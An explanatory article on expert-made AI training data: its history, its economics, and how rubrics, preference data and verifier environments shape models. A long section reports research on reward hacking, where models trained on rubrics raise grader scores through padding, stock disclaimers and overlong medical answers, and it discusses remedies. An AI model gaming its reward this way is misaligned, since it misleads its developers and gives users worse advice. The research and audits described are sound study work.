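# Expert training data for AI, and what skilled work is worth once models can learn from it

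## What is expert training data, and why do AI developers buy it?

Expert training data, or expert data for short, is material that people with professional knowledge make for training or testing AI models. A lawyer may write a memo for the model to imitate, a doctor may grade a chatbot's medical advice, and an accountant may draw up the criteria for a good audit note. The developers of the leading models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, buy much of it from companies that recruit the experts. In October 2026 recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour for such work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

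Who counts as an expert varies from project to project. OpenAI required at least four years in the occupation for *GDPval* (2025), its test of how well models do real professional tasks. Its recruits averaged 14 years and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 machine-learning publications that mention experts and found that researchers often left the word undefined and rarely looked for knowledge outside formal education and certification.

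That habit can miss what a task needs. According to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, an investor's profile of the data company, in 2022 Surge rechecked a Google collection of Reddit posts labelled by emotion and judged 30% of the labels badly wrong. Labellers in India had read excited American slang as anger. The job required knowledge of American internet slang, which no diploma certifies. Surge sells labels itself, so it had a commercial interest in finding errors in Google's.

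### How developers train a model

A language model is a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, developers run text through the model, which repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word. The training program then adjusts the numbers to make the correct fragment more likely next time. Pretraining needs far more text than any group of experts could write to order, so most of the text comes from the web, books and code. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it doesn't reliably answer questions helpfully or finish tasks.

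Developers add those habits in post-training, and most of the expert data they commission is used at this stage. The simplest kind is the demonstration, a complete piece of work that the model learns to imitate. In a preference comparison, an expert reads two answers and picks the better one. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training process adjusts the model's numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score comes from a verifier, which may be a set of software tests, a proof checker, another model or a person. For work with no automatic test, an expert can write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one task, and a model can then score answers against it. To train a model for long jobs, developers build environments, which are simulated workplaces or programs where the model can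 act and receive a score.

Models can also produce training data, which developers call synthetic data. When developers train one model on another's outputs, they call it distillation. Synthetic data costs much less than an attorney's time, so much of the demand for experts depends on how far synthetic data can replace them.

### Three routes from skilled work to a model

AI models are trained on skilled work that developers commission, that is recorded while people do their jobs, or that people have already published. These sources differ in what the worker agreed to and who gets paid.

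Commissioned data is new material made to a buyer's order. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) compares its pricing to consulting. The buyer pays an hourly rate for the expert, plus a fee to the platform that finds, organises and checks the experts. Commissioned data is the main focus of questions about how an expert's judgement alters a model, how reliable that judgement is, who profits from it and whether machine-made data can replace the experts.

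Records captured at work are by-products of a job the worker was doing anyway. An employer may keep drafts and corrections, messages to customers, or a log of what happens on an employee's screen. The wage pays for the work, but whether it also pays for what a model can learn from that work is a matter of bargaining. An experiment summarised by Harvard suggests workers understand this well enough to withhold information. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe a similar arrangement outside employment, in which free or subsidised services have terms that let the provider train models on what users type. A lawyer who corrects a chatbot's draft contract may therefore be supplying expertise without selling it.

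Published work includes articles, books, code and forum answers. The people who created it are usually not party to the deal, if there is one. Of 24 major data agreements that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only seven paid the original creators. The other 17 paid intermediaries such as publishers and platforms. The worry that models get worse when they train on model output arises first with published work, because the web now holds a great deal of machine-written text. Published work also matters most for the labour-market evidence so far, since writers and programmers had put large amounts of their work online before anyone thought of selling it as training data. Questions about ownership and the effect on pay across a whole economy apply to all three routes.

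### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

People tried to put expert knowledge into machines long before language models. In the 1970s and 1980s the main method was the expert system, a program that reasoned from rules engineers had obtained from a specialist. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum argued that such a program's power came mostly from the specialist's knowledge and only secondarily from its method of reasoning. If he was right, the main difficulty in building one was getting that knowledge.

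One of Feigenbaum's examples is PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests at a medical centre in San Francisco. Engineers went through 100 carefully chosen patient cases with a lung physiologist and derived 55 rules of the form "if these measurements, then this finding". One rule used the severity of a patient's airway obstruction and three other measurements to diagnose emphysema, with a weight of 0.9 out of 1. No textbook contained the rules. The expert was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated, because the rules had gaps, contradicted each other, or led logically to a wrong diagnosis. The engineers added and repaired rules until most of these faults were gone. They then tested the program on 150 new cases, and its diagnoses matched the expert's in roughly 90% to 100% of them, depending on the disease and how close a match they required.

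Feigenbaum thought all this labour was necessary because experts cannot say how they work, even when they are willing to. He wrote that the typical expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing." PUFF took less than 50 hours of the expert's time, but it interpreted only one family of tests and borrowed its reasoning engine from an earlier program. In broader fields, drawing out the knowledge took up the largest share of development time, and a rule set that grew by small additions became very hard to keep consistent. Researchers came to call the problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

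The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that we know things we cannot tell, and that skills are the clearest example. A cyclist attends to the ride as a whole rather than to the many small movements it relies on, and so can make those movements correctly without being able to list them. Polanyi extended the point to intellectual skills. Medical students can memorise the symptoms of a disease, but the list is useless to them until they learn to apply it to patients. He also cited experiments in which people came to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables, yet named the wrong syllables when asked to identify them.

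Polanyi granted that an observer can recover some of this tacit knowledge by identifying some of the movements in a skill, as motion studies do. But he thought the result was always incomplete, because a learner must still discover how to put the movements together. On his account, a teacher passes on a skill by pointing to examples, and the pupil must use intelligence to discover what the teacher could not say.

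Economists turned the same idea into a theory of which jobs computers would take. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if people did not understand the rules well enough to write them down. Their model of production is short:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

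Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital, L_N is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computers and routine labour are added together, so each can replace the other, and pay for routine work falls as computing gets cheaper. Nonroutine labour multiplies the rest, so adding cheap computing raises the value of an extra hour of nonroutine work. For example, a fast search of the case law makes a good lawyer more productive.

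American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the theory well. From the 1970s routine work declined and nonroutine analytic work grew, most of all in the industries that were computerising fastest. The model could explain about 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. This was reassuring for skilled workers, but only as long as computers needed explicit instructions. Autor and colleagues wrote that this need was a binding constraint "at present", and mentioned neural networks in a footnote as a technology that had so far played little part. Machines now do two of the tasks they gave as examples of nonroutine work, driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque.

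Engineers stopped asking experts for the rules behind their work. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) described computer scientists building machines that infer, from human examples, the rules people apply but cannot state. Autor still thought the remaining obstacles were immense. But in principle, experts could now teach a machine without explaining anything, by doing the work or recognising good work many times over where the machine could learn from the results.

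### From crowd labelling to professionals

Learning from examples replaced one shortage with another, because someone had to supply examples with the right answers attached. Almost anyone could label pictures. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes how developers sent the work out in small pieces through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where many people labelled items independently for little or no pay. Specialised firms took on similar jobs. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) includes a company in Sofia whose workers outlined and labelled objects in images for a fee per picture. Some labellers had considerable training, and the annotators in *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) included graduates in civil and mechanical engineering. But they had little room to use their own judgement, because small groups of researchers and AI practitioners generally wrote the categories and instructions.

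Training chatbots took more than labels. According to 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), thousands of contractors working for companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI wrote example answers for a helpful assistant and graded the model's own, and ChatGPT owes much of its fluency to them. By 2025 the industry had begun to worry that this method was reaching its limits. Models trained on such grades sounded clever but remained too unreliable for much practical work. A grader without the relevant training can tell whether a tax opinion reads well, but may not know whether it is right.

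Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs and passes its tests, so a model can improve by trial and error without human involvement. No such test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy. 科技迷M reports that developers responded by having tests made, and have spent billions of dollars getting professionals to describe in detail what good work in their field consists of. Meanwhile, developers were turning from chatbots to agents, models that carry out a job over many steps, a shift Contrary Research dates to 2024. Agents needed environments to practise in, and by August 2026 these were the product Surge promoted most.

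One worker, Katya (a pseudonym), joined a project run by Mercor after AI had largely automated her field, content marketing. Mercor was founded in 2023 as a hiring platform and moved into training data because AI developers kept asking it for professionals. Katya and several hundred others invented questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed everything that made the answer ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed it afterwards. Nobody told her which company's model she was training, and the project stopped without warning two days after she started.

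Her list of criteria partly brings back Feigenbaum's problem, because an expert writing a rubric has to give the reasons an answer is good. For a demonstration she only has to do the work, and for a preference comparison she only has to recognise good work. If Polanyi was right, she will never manage to list some of what makes an answer good, and a model trained against the list will learn only what is on it. Unlike PUFF, though, a rubric has to cover only one task rather than a whole field, and the model that applies it already understands the subject fairly well.

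Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions that the people doing this work include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees working a second job in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find a job. Expert data has added to older, much cheaper data work without replacing it. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) finds that underpaid workers doing very small tasks on platforms still supply most of the labour behind AI as a whole. A Rutgers University article on research by Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol calls the era of web scraping and cheap annotation "largely over" at the leading developers, which may be true of the data those developers most want to buy.

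### Two claims about where this leads

The first claim is that experts who sell their knowledge destroy its value. The Star made this claim in the headline of *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), and Katya said much the same of her job training a model to do work she had already lost to one. The economic argument starts with data being nonrival, meaning that many people can use it at once without using it up. An hour of a lawyer's time serves one client, while a record of how the lawyer reasons can serve any number, and the lawyer is paid once for making it. Wolfe and Dangol ask what becomes of expert careers if expertise turns into a cheap commodity. They studied the public posts of five data companies and their chief executives, along with 29 podcast appearances from the second half of 2025, and concluded that the future these companies describe for experts resembles low-wage gig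 work. This material shows what the buyers and brokers of expertise expect, but it doesn't show what will happen to anyone's pay.

The opposing claim is that models will always need fresh expertise. Contrary Research argues that each change in training methods has changed the human part of the work but never eliminated it. Surge shares this belief and has a financial interest in it. Autor (2024) observes in the magazine *Noema* that farriers and typesetters once earned a premium for skills that have since lost most of their market, while software engineers and oncologists have prospered in occupations that did not exist until some innovation created the need for them. If knowledge keeps changing, records of it will go out of date and people will have to make new ones.

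Both claims could turn out to be true of different people. Developers might keep buying expertise for decades, each year from a different and perhaps smaller set of experts. Those whose knowledge developers had already recorded might find that nobody would pay for it again.

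## How does an expert's judgement change a model?

A training program can use an expert's work or judgement only after turning it into a quantity it can calculate, which loses some of what she knows. How much is lost depends on whether she wrote a memo, chose between two memos, listed what a good memo contains, or built a task for the model to practise on.

### Demonstrations

A demonstration might be a legal analysis or a financial model, to take two examples from a profile of Mercor by Contrary Research. The training program cuts the expert's finished text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it looks up the model's probability for the token she actually wrote next, given the task and everything before that point. From these probabilities it computes a penalty, called the loss:

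Loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the task, y_t is the t-th token of the expert's text, p is the model's probability for that token, and Σ means the sum over all the tokens. A token with a probability of 99% adds about 0.01 to the loss, while one at 1% adds about 4.6. The program adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the total, and after many examples the model tends to write as the experts did. Pretraining uses the same calculation on text from the web.

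Imitation is a good way to teach a model how to approach a job it would otherwise hardly attempt. *Agent-R²* (2026) trained a small model to produce office documents. The model first learned to inspect files and use tools from 3,000 records of completed work, then practised on 1,000 other tasks and learned from its scores.

Under this formula, imitation weights every token equally, so the one word that reverses a legal conclusion counts no more than a word in the greeting. The model gets no credit for an equally good memo that takes a different approach. The program also trains the model only on the expert's text, so the model gets no correction of its own mistakes and little practice at recovering from them.

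### Preference comparisons

A physician might read two chains of diagnostic reasoning and pick the sounder one, even if she couldn't explain why. A single choice says nothing about new answers, so developers use many choices to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns every answer a number r. It predicts the expert's choice from the difference between two such numbers:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

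If r_A and r_B are equal, the predicted chance that the expert prefers answer A is 50%. If r_A is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. When the expert picks A, the loss is −log P(A beats B), and the program raises r_A and lowers r_B. It changes them more if the prediction was badly wrong. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the main model produce answers with a high r. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI combined demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning in this way to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

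Only the differences between values of r matter, because adding 10 to every r would leave all the predictions unchanged. A high r therefore means that experts would prefer an answer to the alternatives, which may all be poor. The data also doesn't record why an expert chose an answer. If doctors often prefer answers that name the right drug, and those answers happen to be longer, the reward model may learn to favour length. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward models tend to pick up on length, formatting and annotators' biases, and that the method needs a large number of comparisons.

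### Rubrics

An expert who writes a rubric supplies the missing reasons. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 lawyers and finance professionals wrote 1,100 tasks, each with 10 to 30 criteria. In one task, a user asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock without being forced to sell assets. An answer earns 10 points for giving the correct liquidity ratio formula and 7 for advising the bank to use borrowing it has arranged in advance. Each criterion must test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer, and contain all the information needed to check it. Criteria carry weights from −10 to +10, with negative weights for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

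A grader, usually another language model, decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is then:

Score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

"Meeting" a criterion with a negative weight means committing the fault, which lowers the score.

Suppose a company's treasurer wants to know whether the company will still satisfy the conditions of its bank loan if interest rates rise by two percentage points. A finance expert writes this rubric for the memo:

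- +5: concludes that the company would breach the loan's limit on interest costs, and shows the calculation
- +3: separates the debts whose interest would rise from those at a fixed rate
- +2: recommends asking the bank for a waiver before the next test date
- −5: cites a clause that is not in the loan agreement

The positive weights add up to 10. The model writes four memos, and the grader marks them.

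| Memo | Criteria met | Score | Advantage | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5, +3, +2 | 1.0 | +0.3 | more likely |
| B | +5, +3 | 0.8 | +0.1 | more likely |
| C | +5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | less likely |
| D | +5, +3, +2, −5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | less likely |

The advantage is a memo's score minus the group's mean, which is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.7. This comparison within a group is the core of a widely used method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. As Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, set it out, GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. That is about 0.21 here, so the four advantages become +1.41, +0.47, −0.94 and −0.94. Leaving out some safeguards against large jumps, the program then changes the model's numbers in proportion to

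Σ (advantage of memo i) × ∇ log p(memo i | task)

The symbol ∇ log p is the direction of change that would make a memo more probable. The program moves the model in that direction for memos A and B and in the opposite direction for C and D. Imitation training uses the same direction, but for the expert's text instead of the model's own, and always with a positive weight. With a rubric, the expert doesn't have to write the memo, but the model must produce good memos by itself at least sometimes for there to be anything to reward.

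A memo's advantage depends on the other scores in its group. In a weaker group scoring 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the thin memo C would have an advantage of +0.3, the same as the perfect memo's above. If all four memos scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Rubric writers therefore try to set tasks that current models sometimes get right. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) describe experts at Surge AI testing tasks on leading models and adjusting the difficulty until the scores spread out. The paper also points out that a long rubric rewards partial progress, since an answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria scores well above one that meets 15.

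However, memo C, which is thin but sound, gets the same score as memo D, which contains an invented clause. A memo that got the main conclusion wrong but met the other two positive criteria would also get that score. The summed score hides differences that would matter a great deal to the finance expert.

*FinProBench* (2026) derives its criteria from 1,723 real documents in 57 financial occupations, to catch standards that a rubric's writer might not think to list. The premise is that some professional standards appear only in finished work. The results suggest that a well-instructed model can approximate a rubric where the conventions are common knowledge, and that real documents matter most for standards specific to a role.

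### Environments with a verifier

Contrary Research describes a customer service environment with a simulated ticket queue, customer histories, help articles and rules for escalating cases. The expert sets the tasks and decides what counts as completing them. Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor bought Deeptune this year because Deeptune's team had recreated hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in.

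In the simplest case, the verifier returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Gunjal and colleagues observe that this is a rubric with a single criterion, and advantages are calculated the same way. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the mean score is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The model can learn a way of doing the job that no expert demonstrated, because the verifier checks only the result.

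Surge's CoreCraft environment simulates a company's customer support and checks models' work against rubrics written by experts. A search for "Vortex Labs" finds nothing, because the system stores the name without a space. Weaker models accept the empty result and carry on, while better ones try another search. A demonstration in which the expert typed the name correctly would not have exposed the problem. Mehta and colleagues report that one pass through the training tasks raised the score of GLM 4.6, a large open model, from 25.4% to 36.8% on CoreCraft tasks it had not practised. Its score on Toolathlon, an outside test that includes managing servers and grading coursework, rose from 18.8% to 25.6%.

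A verifier that checks only the outcome can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes projects that supplement pass-or-fail checks with rubrics for the reasoning. Automatic checks can also be shallow. Mehta and colleagues note that in one well-known test of following instructions, nonsense can pass as long as it avoids commas and the letter "c".

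### HealthBench and the reliability of graders

Much of the research on rubrics is in medicine, and most of that uses HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 health conversations. The rubrics for these conversations contain 48,562 criteria. Some criteria cover factual accuracy, while others cover requesting missing information or referring emergencies to hospital.

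A training run produces millions of answers, too many to pay physicians to mark, so a model applies the rubrics. OpenAI had physicians mark a sample to check whether the model marks as they do. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a grader misses cases or raises false alarms, and macro F1 averages it over criteria met and criteria not met. The paper also reports that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between two physicians and between the model and a physician.

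By that measure, the grader was about as good as a second doctor, partly because doctors often disagree with one another. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) later found a slightly less favourable result in a small comparison on 52 HealthBench cases, where graders' agreement with physicians was 0.667 to 0.674 and physicians' agreement with each other was 0.728. In law and finance, Akyürek and colleagues compared their chosen grader model with experts on answers to 101 PRBench tasks. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.801, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.813.

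All of these comparisons used ordinary answers. During training, a model's answers become increasingly suited to its particular grader, so agreement measured beforehand can overstate how reliable the grader will remain.

### Does rubric training work?

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI ran the experiment that did most to establish rubrics as a training method. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, write 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. For the main runs, GPT-4o or o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers because human-written rubrics were scarce.

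One of their medical questions shows how a rubric can reward judgement that a formula leaves out. It is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The textbook formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is about 150, since correcting the problem too fast can cause harm. A response earns 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending the smaller dose, and 4 for explaining why.

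To compare forms of expert data directly, they trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations in several ways and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A grader's mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| A grader's mark out of ten, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
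| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with the physicians' rubrics scored 14 points higher than training to imitate expert answers. Part of that gap may come from the test, which also scores answers by physicians' rubrics and so favours a model trained with such rubrics. But in the main runs, rubric training also beat training with the plain mark out of ten by up to 7%, in relative terms, on a multiple-choice science test that uses no rubric, so the model had learned more than how to do well on one benchmark. A single generic rubric for every question, with criteria such as being concise, did worse than rubrics specific to each question.

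The models did slightly better than the physicians at writing rubrics, but they worked from reference answers and did worse without them. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the data company Handshake AI, builds rubrics automatically but still evaluates them partly by how closely the resulting scores follow those from expert-written rubrics.

Other evidence suggests that a rubric method may need little expert data. Mehta and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion adjustable numbers on about 900 tasks, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts. On tasks held back from training, the share of criteria it met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, half a percentage point below a model about 60 times its size that had not had this training. The largest improvements on outside tests came in long conversations, although all the training tasks were single requests. The result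 comes from one training run, and Surge sells this kind of data.

Imitation sometimes works better than training on rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared two models of the same size, one trained on example answers and the other on rubrics. The model trained on examples scored higher on HealthBench, 35.1 to 31.9, but its score on a medical exam fell from 65.2 to 59.5, about twice the drop caused by rubric training. The quality of the examples probably matters as much as the choice of method.

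### How a model satisfies a rubric without doing the job

A rubric score is a proxy for the quality of the work, and a model trained on it for long enough may raise the score without improving the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen without intent, because an answer that scores well for a bad reason still has a positive advantage, and the program makes such answers more likely.

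Sometimes the grader is at fault. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak grader or a strong one, and had three leading models mark the answers again. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria for which the model being trained had newly earned credit. On medical questions, the share of this new credit that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the training run with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

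Researchers sorted 53,447 of these false credits and found the same kinds of error with both graders. The graders credited answers that contained only one of two things a criterion required, inferred claims the answers never made, or accepted a related idea as the right one. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that a grader could still give credit after researchers deleted the required information from an answer.

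One grading error can change what a model learns. Suppose the grader in the treasurer's example wrongly gives memo C the 3 points for separating the debts. C's score rises to 0.8 and the group's mean rises to 0.775. C's advantage therefore moves from −0.2 to +0.025, so the program now makes the model more likely to write the thin memo.

A better grader doesn't help where the rubric has gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers their medical model gave before and after training with the strong grader. Leading models using the rubric as judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. When the same judges worked without a rubric, they preferred the earlier version's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about one point, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by almost three.

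The probable reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to errors it should avoid or claims the grader had to check for truth. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways it might mislead. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that rewards advice to consult a healthcare provider. A model can earn those points by ending every answer with a stock disclaimer.

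*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to the way points are added up. If a correct decision to send a patient to hospital and a reminder to drink water carry equal weight, the points for the reminder are much easier to earn. The researchers tested this before any training by editing 300 answers. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9.

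Training then produced the behaviour that the rubric's scoring rewarded. The model's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians wrote to judge whether it had made the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in a long text.

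These experiments used small models, rubrics written by other models, and models as the final judges. Mehta and colleagues looked for the same problem after training on expert-written rubrics and saw no general decline in quality, but they relied on reading a sample of answers and give no figures. Gunjal and colleagues trained on physicians' rubrics, but they measured the result with more rubrics of the same kind, which would probably have missed the problem. In HealthBench, whose criteria were written by physicians, about 76% of the weight is on things an answer should include. Having experts write the rubrics seems to reduce the imbalance but not remove it.

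### Remedies

The most direct remedy is a stronger grader. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, it cut the decline in overall quality by more than half, but the untrained model still did better. Yang and colleagues reported that their stronger grader cost 20 times as much as the one they used for training, so they could afford it only for occasional checks.

Those checks suggest another remedy, which is to stop training before quality falls. In one of their medical runs, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. A developer who watched only the training grader would have had no reason to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They showed the model the rubric, collected the answers it then wrote, and measured how likely the same model was to produce those answers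 without the rubric. This measure stopped improving at about the time real quality did. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a grader to study when a model begins to exploit them.

Yang and colleagues also tried leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, dropping the same ones for every answer in a group. A trick that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded only some of the time. For their largest model, leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

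Another approach, used in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, is to put criteria into groups and add a group's weight to the score only if the answer meets every requirement in the group and has none of the faults it lists. In the treasurer's example, the main conclusion and the invented clause could form one group, with a weight of 10, and the two minor criteria another, with a weight of 5. Memo A would still score 1.0. B and C would each score 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67, and D would fall to 0.33, so training would now most strongly discourage D, the memo with the invented clause. The drawback is that B no longer gets credit for doing more than C.

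A full version of this scheme also describes how each group can fail. With it, the score on the physicians' criteria was 36.8 instead of 26.0, though still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The rubric score also rose, and the answer about the baby shrank by half and met both criteria. Mercor uses a related idea in a test of consumer tasks, in which an answer must meet the user's main need before it can earn any other points.

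The trained models write a lot, and one response is to penalise length. HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 queries from clinicians, adjusts its scores for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026). But shortening the trained model's answers by 42% did not change its score on the physicians' criteria, so the length was more a side effect than the cause of that score.

The remaining remedies require work on the rubric before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a model to find and repair rubric defects. At Surge, the expert marks an answer by hand and checks that the grader agrees, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the grader's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poet to avoid alliteration, and the grader flagged the words "his heart", so the expert had to specify what kind of alliteration counts.

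Penalties may be the hardest part of a rubric to automate. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the model-written penalties from their rubrics made no difference to the result. They suggested that anticipating a model's worst mistakes often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. A model's mistakes also change as it trains, so the first rubric may not cover later ones. If so, developers will need experts to keep reading what the model writes after the first rubric is finished.

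## How reliable is expert data, and what does quality buy?

Experts make mistakes, and a training program uses their answer keys even when they are wrong. The best evidence of how often experts err comes from audits of public test sets, since developers seldom publish their training data. Companies build training tasks in much the same way as these test sets, so the audits are probably a fair guide to errors in training data too.

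### Flawed coding tasks

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix a reported bug in one of 12 open-source Python programs. A fix counts if it passes hidden tests taken from the human programmer's original fix. For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had 93 experienced developers check 1,699 of the tasks. Three of them separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description left out something essential and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 or flagged another major problem.

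Reviewers objected to the description in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%, and OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks. One task's tests required an exact warning message that the description never mentioned. OpenAI chose 500 of the tasks that passed and named the set SWE-bench Verified. The best score of GPT-4o, its model at the time, rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so some of the model's earlier failures were due to flawed tasks rather than difficulty.

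Dropping a task after a single complaint is a strict rule. Suppose each of three reviewers independently notices a real flaw 60% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound task 10% of the time. Together they would catch 94% of the flawed tasks (1 − 0.4³), so few flaws should have survived, but they would also reject 27% of the sound tasks (1 − 0.9³).

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required one way of writing the solution, such as using a function called "get_annotation" that the task description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that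 weren't in the description.

These 138 tasks were a hard subset, so the error rate for the whole set is lower. About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed, which is compatible with the research group Epoch AI's view that the set's error rate was relatively low. But the best models had reached 80.9%, and a model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 would score about 84%, so only about 3 of the remaining 19 percentage points could measure real improvement.

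The 2024 reviewers probably missed these flaws because they had to imagine which valid solutions a test might reject, whereas the later team could start from tasks that a strong model kept failing. Adding a second and third reviewer helps little if all three find the same flaws hard to foresee.

A published test also loses value as models learn its answers. Every model OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task wording. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in one case after recalling a parameter from the program's release notes.

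OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of all the tasks, while a review by AI agents, with a human making the final decision, found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the flaws raise scores because the tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, but only about 70% were sound, so they must have passed some broken ones.

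Flaws like these would do different kinds of damage in a training environment. If the tests require a function name that nobody could guess, every attempt scores zero and the developer has wasted the computing time. A thin test is worse, because it rewards incomplete repairs and so makes the model more likely to produce them in future.

### Wrong answers and undecidable ones

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from specialists. The team attracted questions with a prize pool and kept those that leading models got wrong. Reviewers did not have to spend more than five minutes checking a solution.

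Keeping only the questions that models get wrong raises the share of questions with errors. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 95. The filter removes those 76 and leaves 19 sound questions. It also keeps nearly all 5 of the flawed ones, because correct answers to them are marked wrong. The error rate rises from 5% to about 21%.

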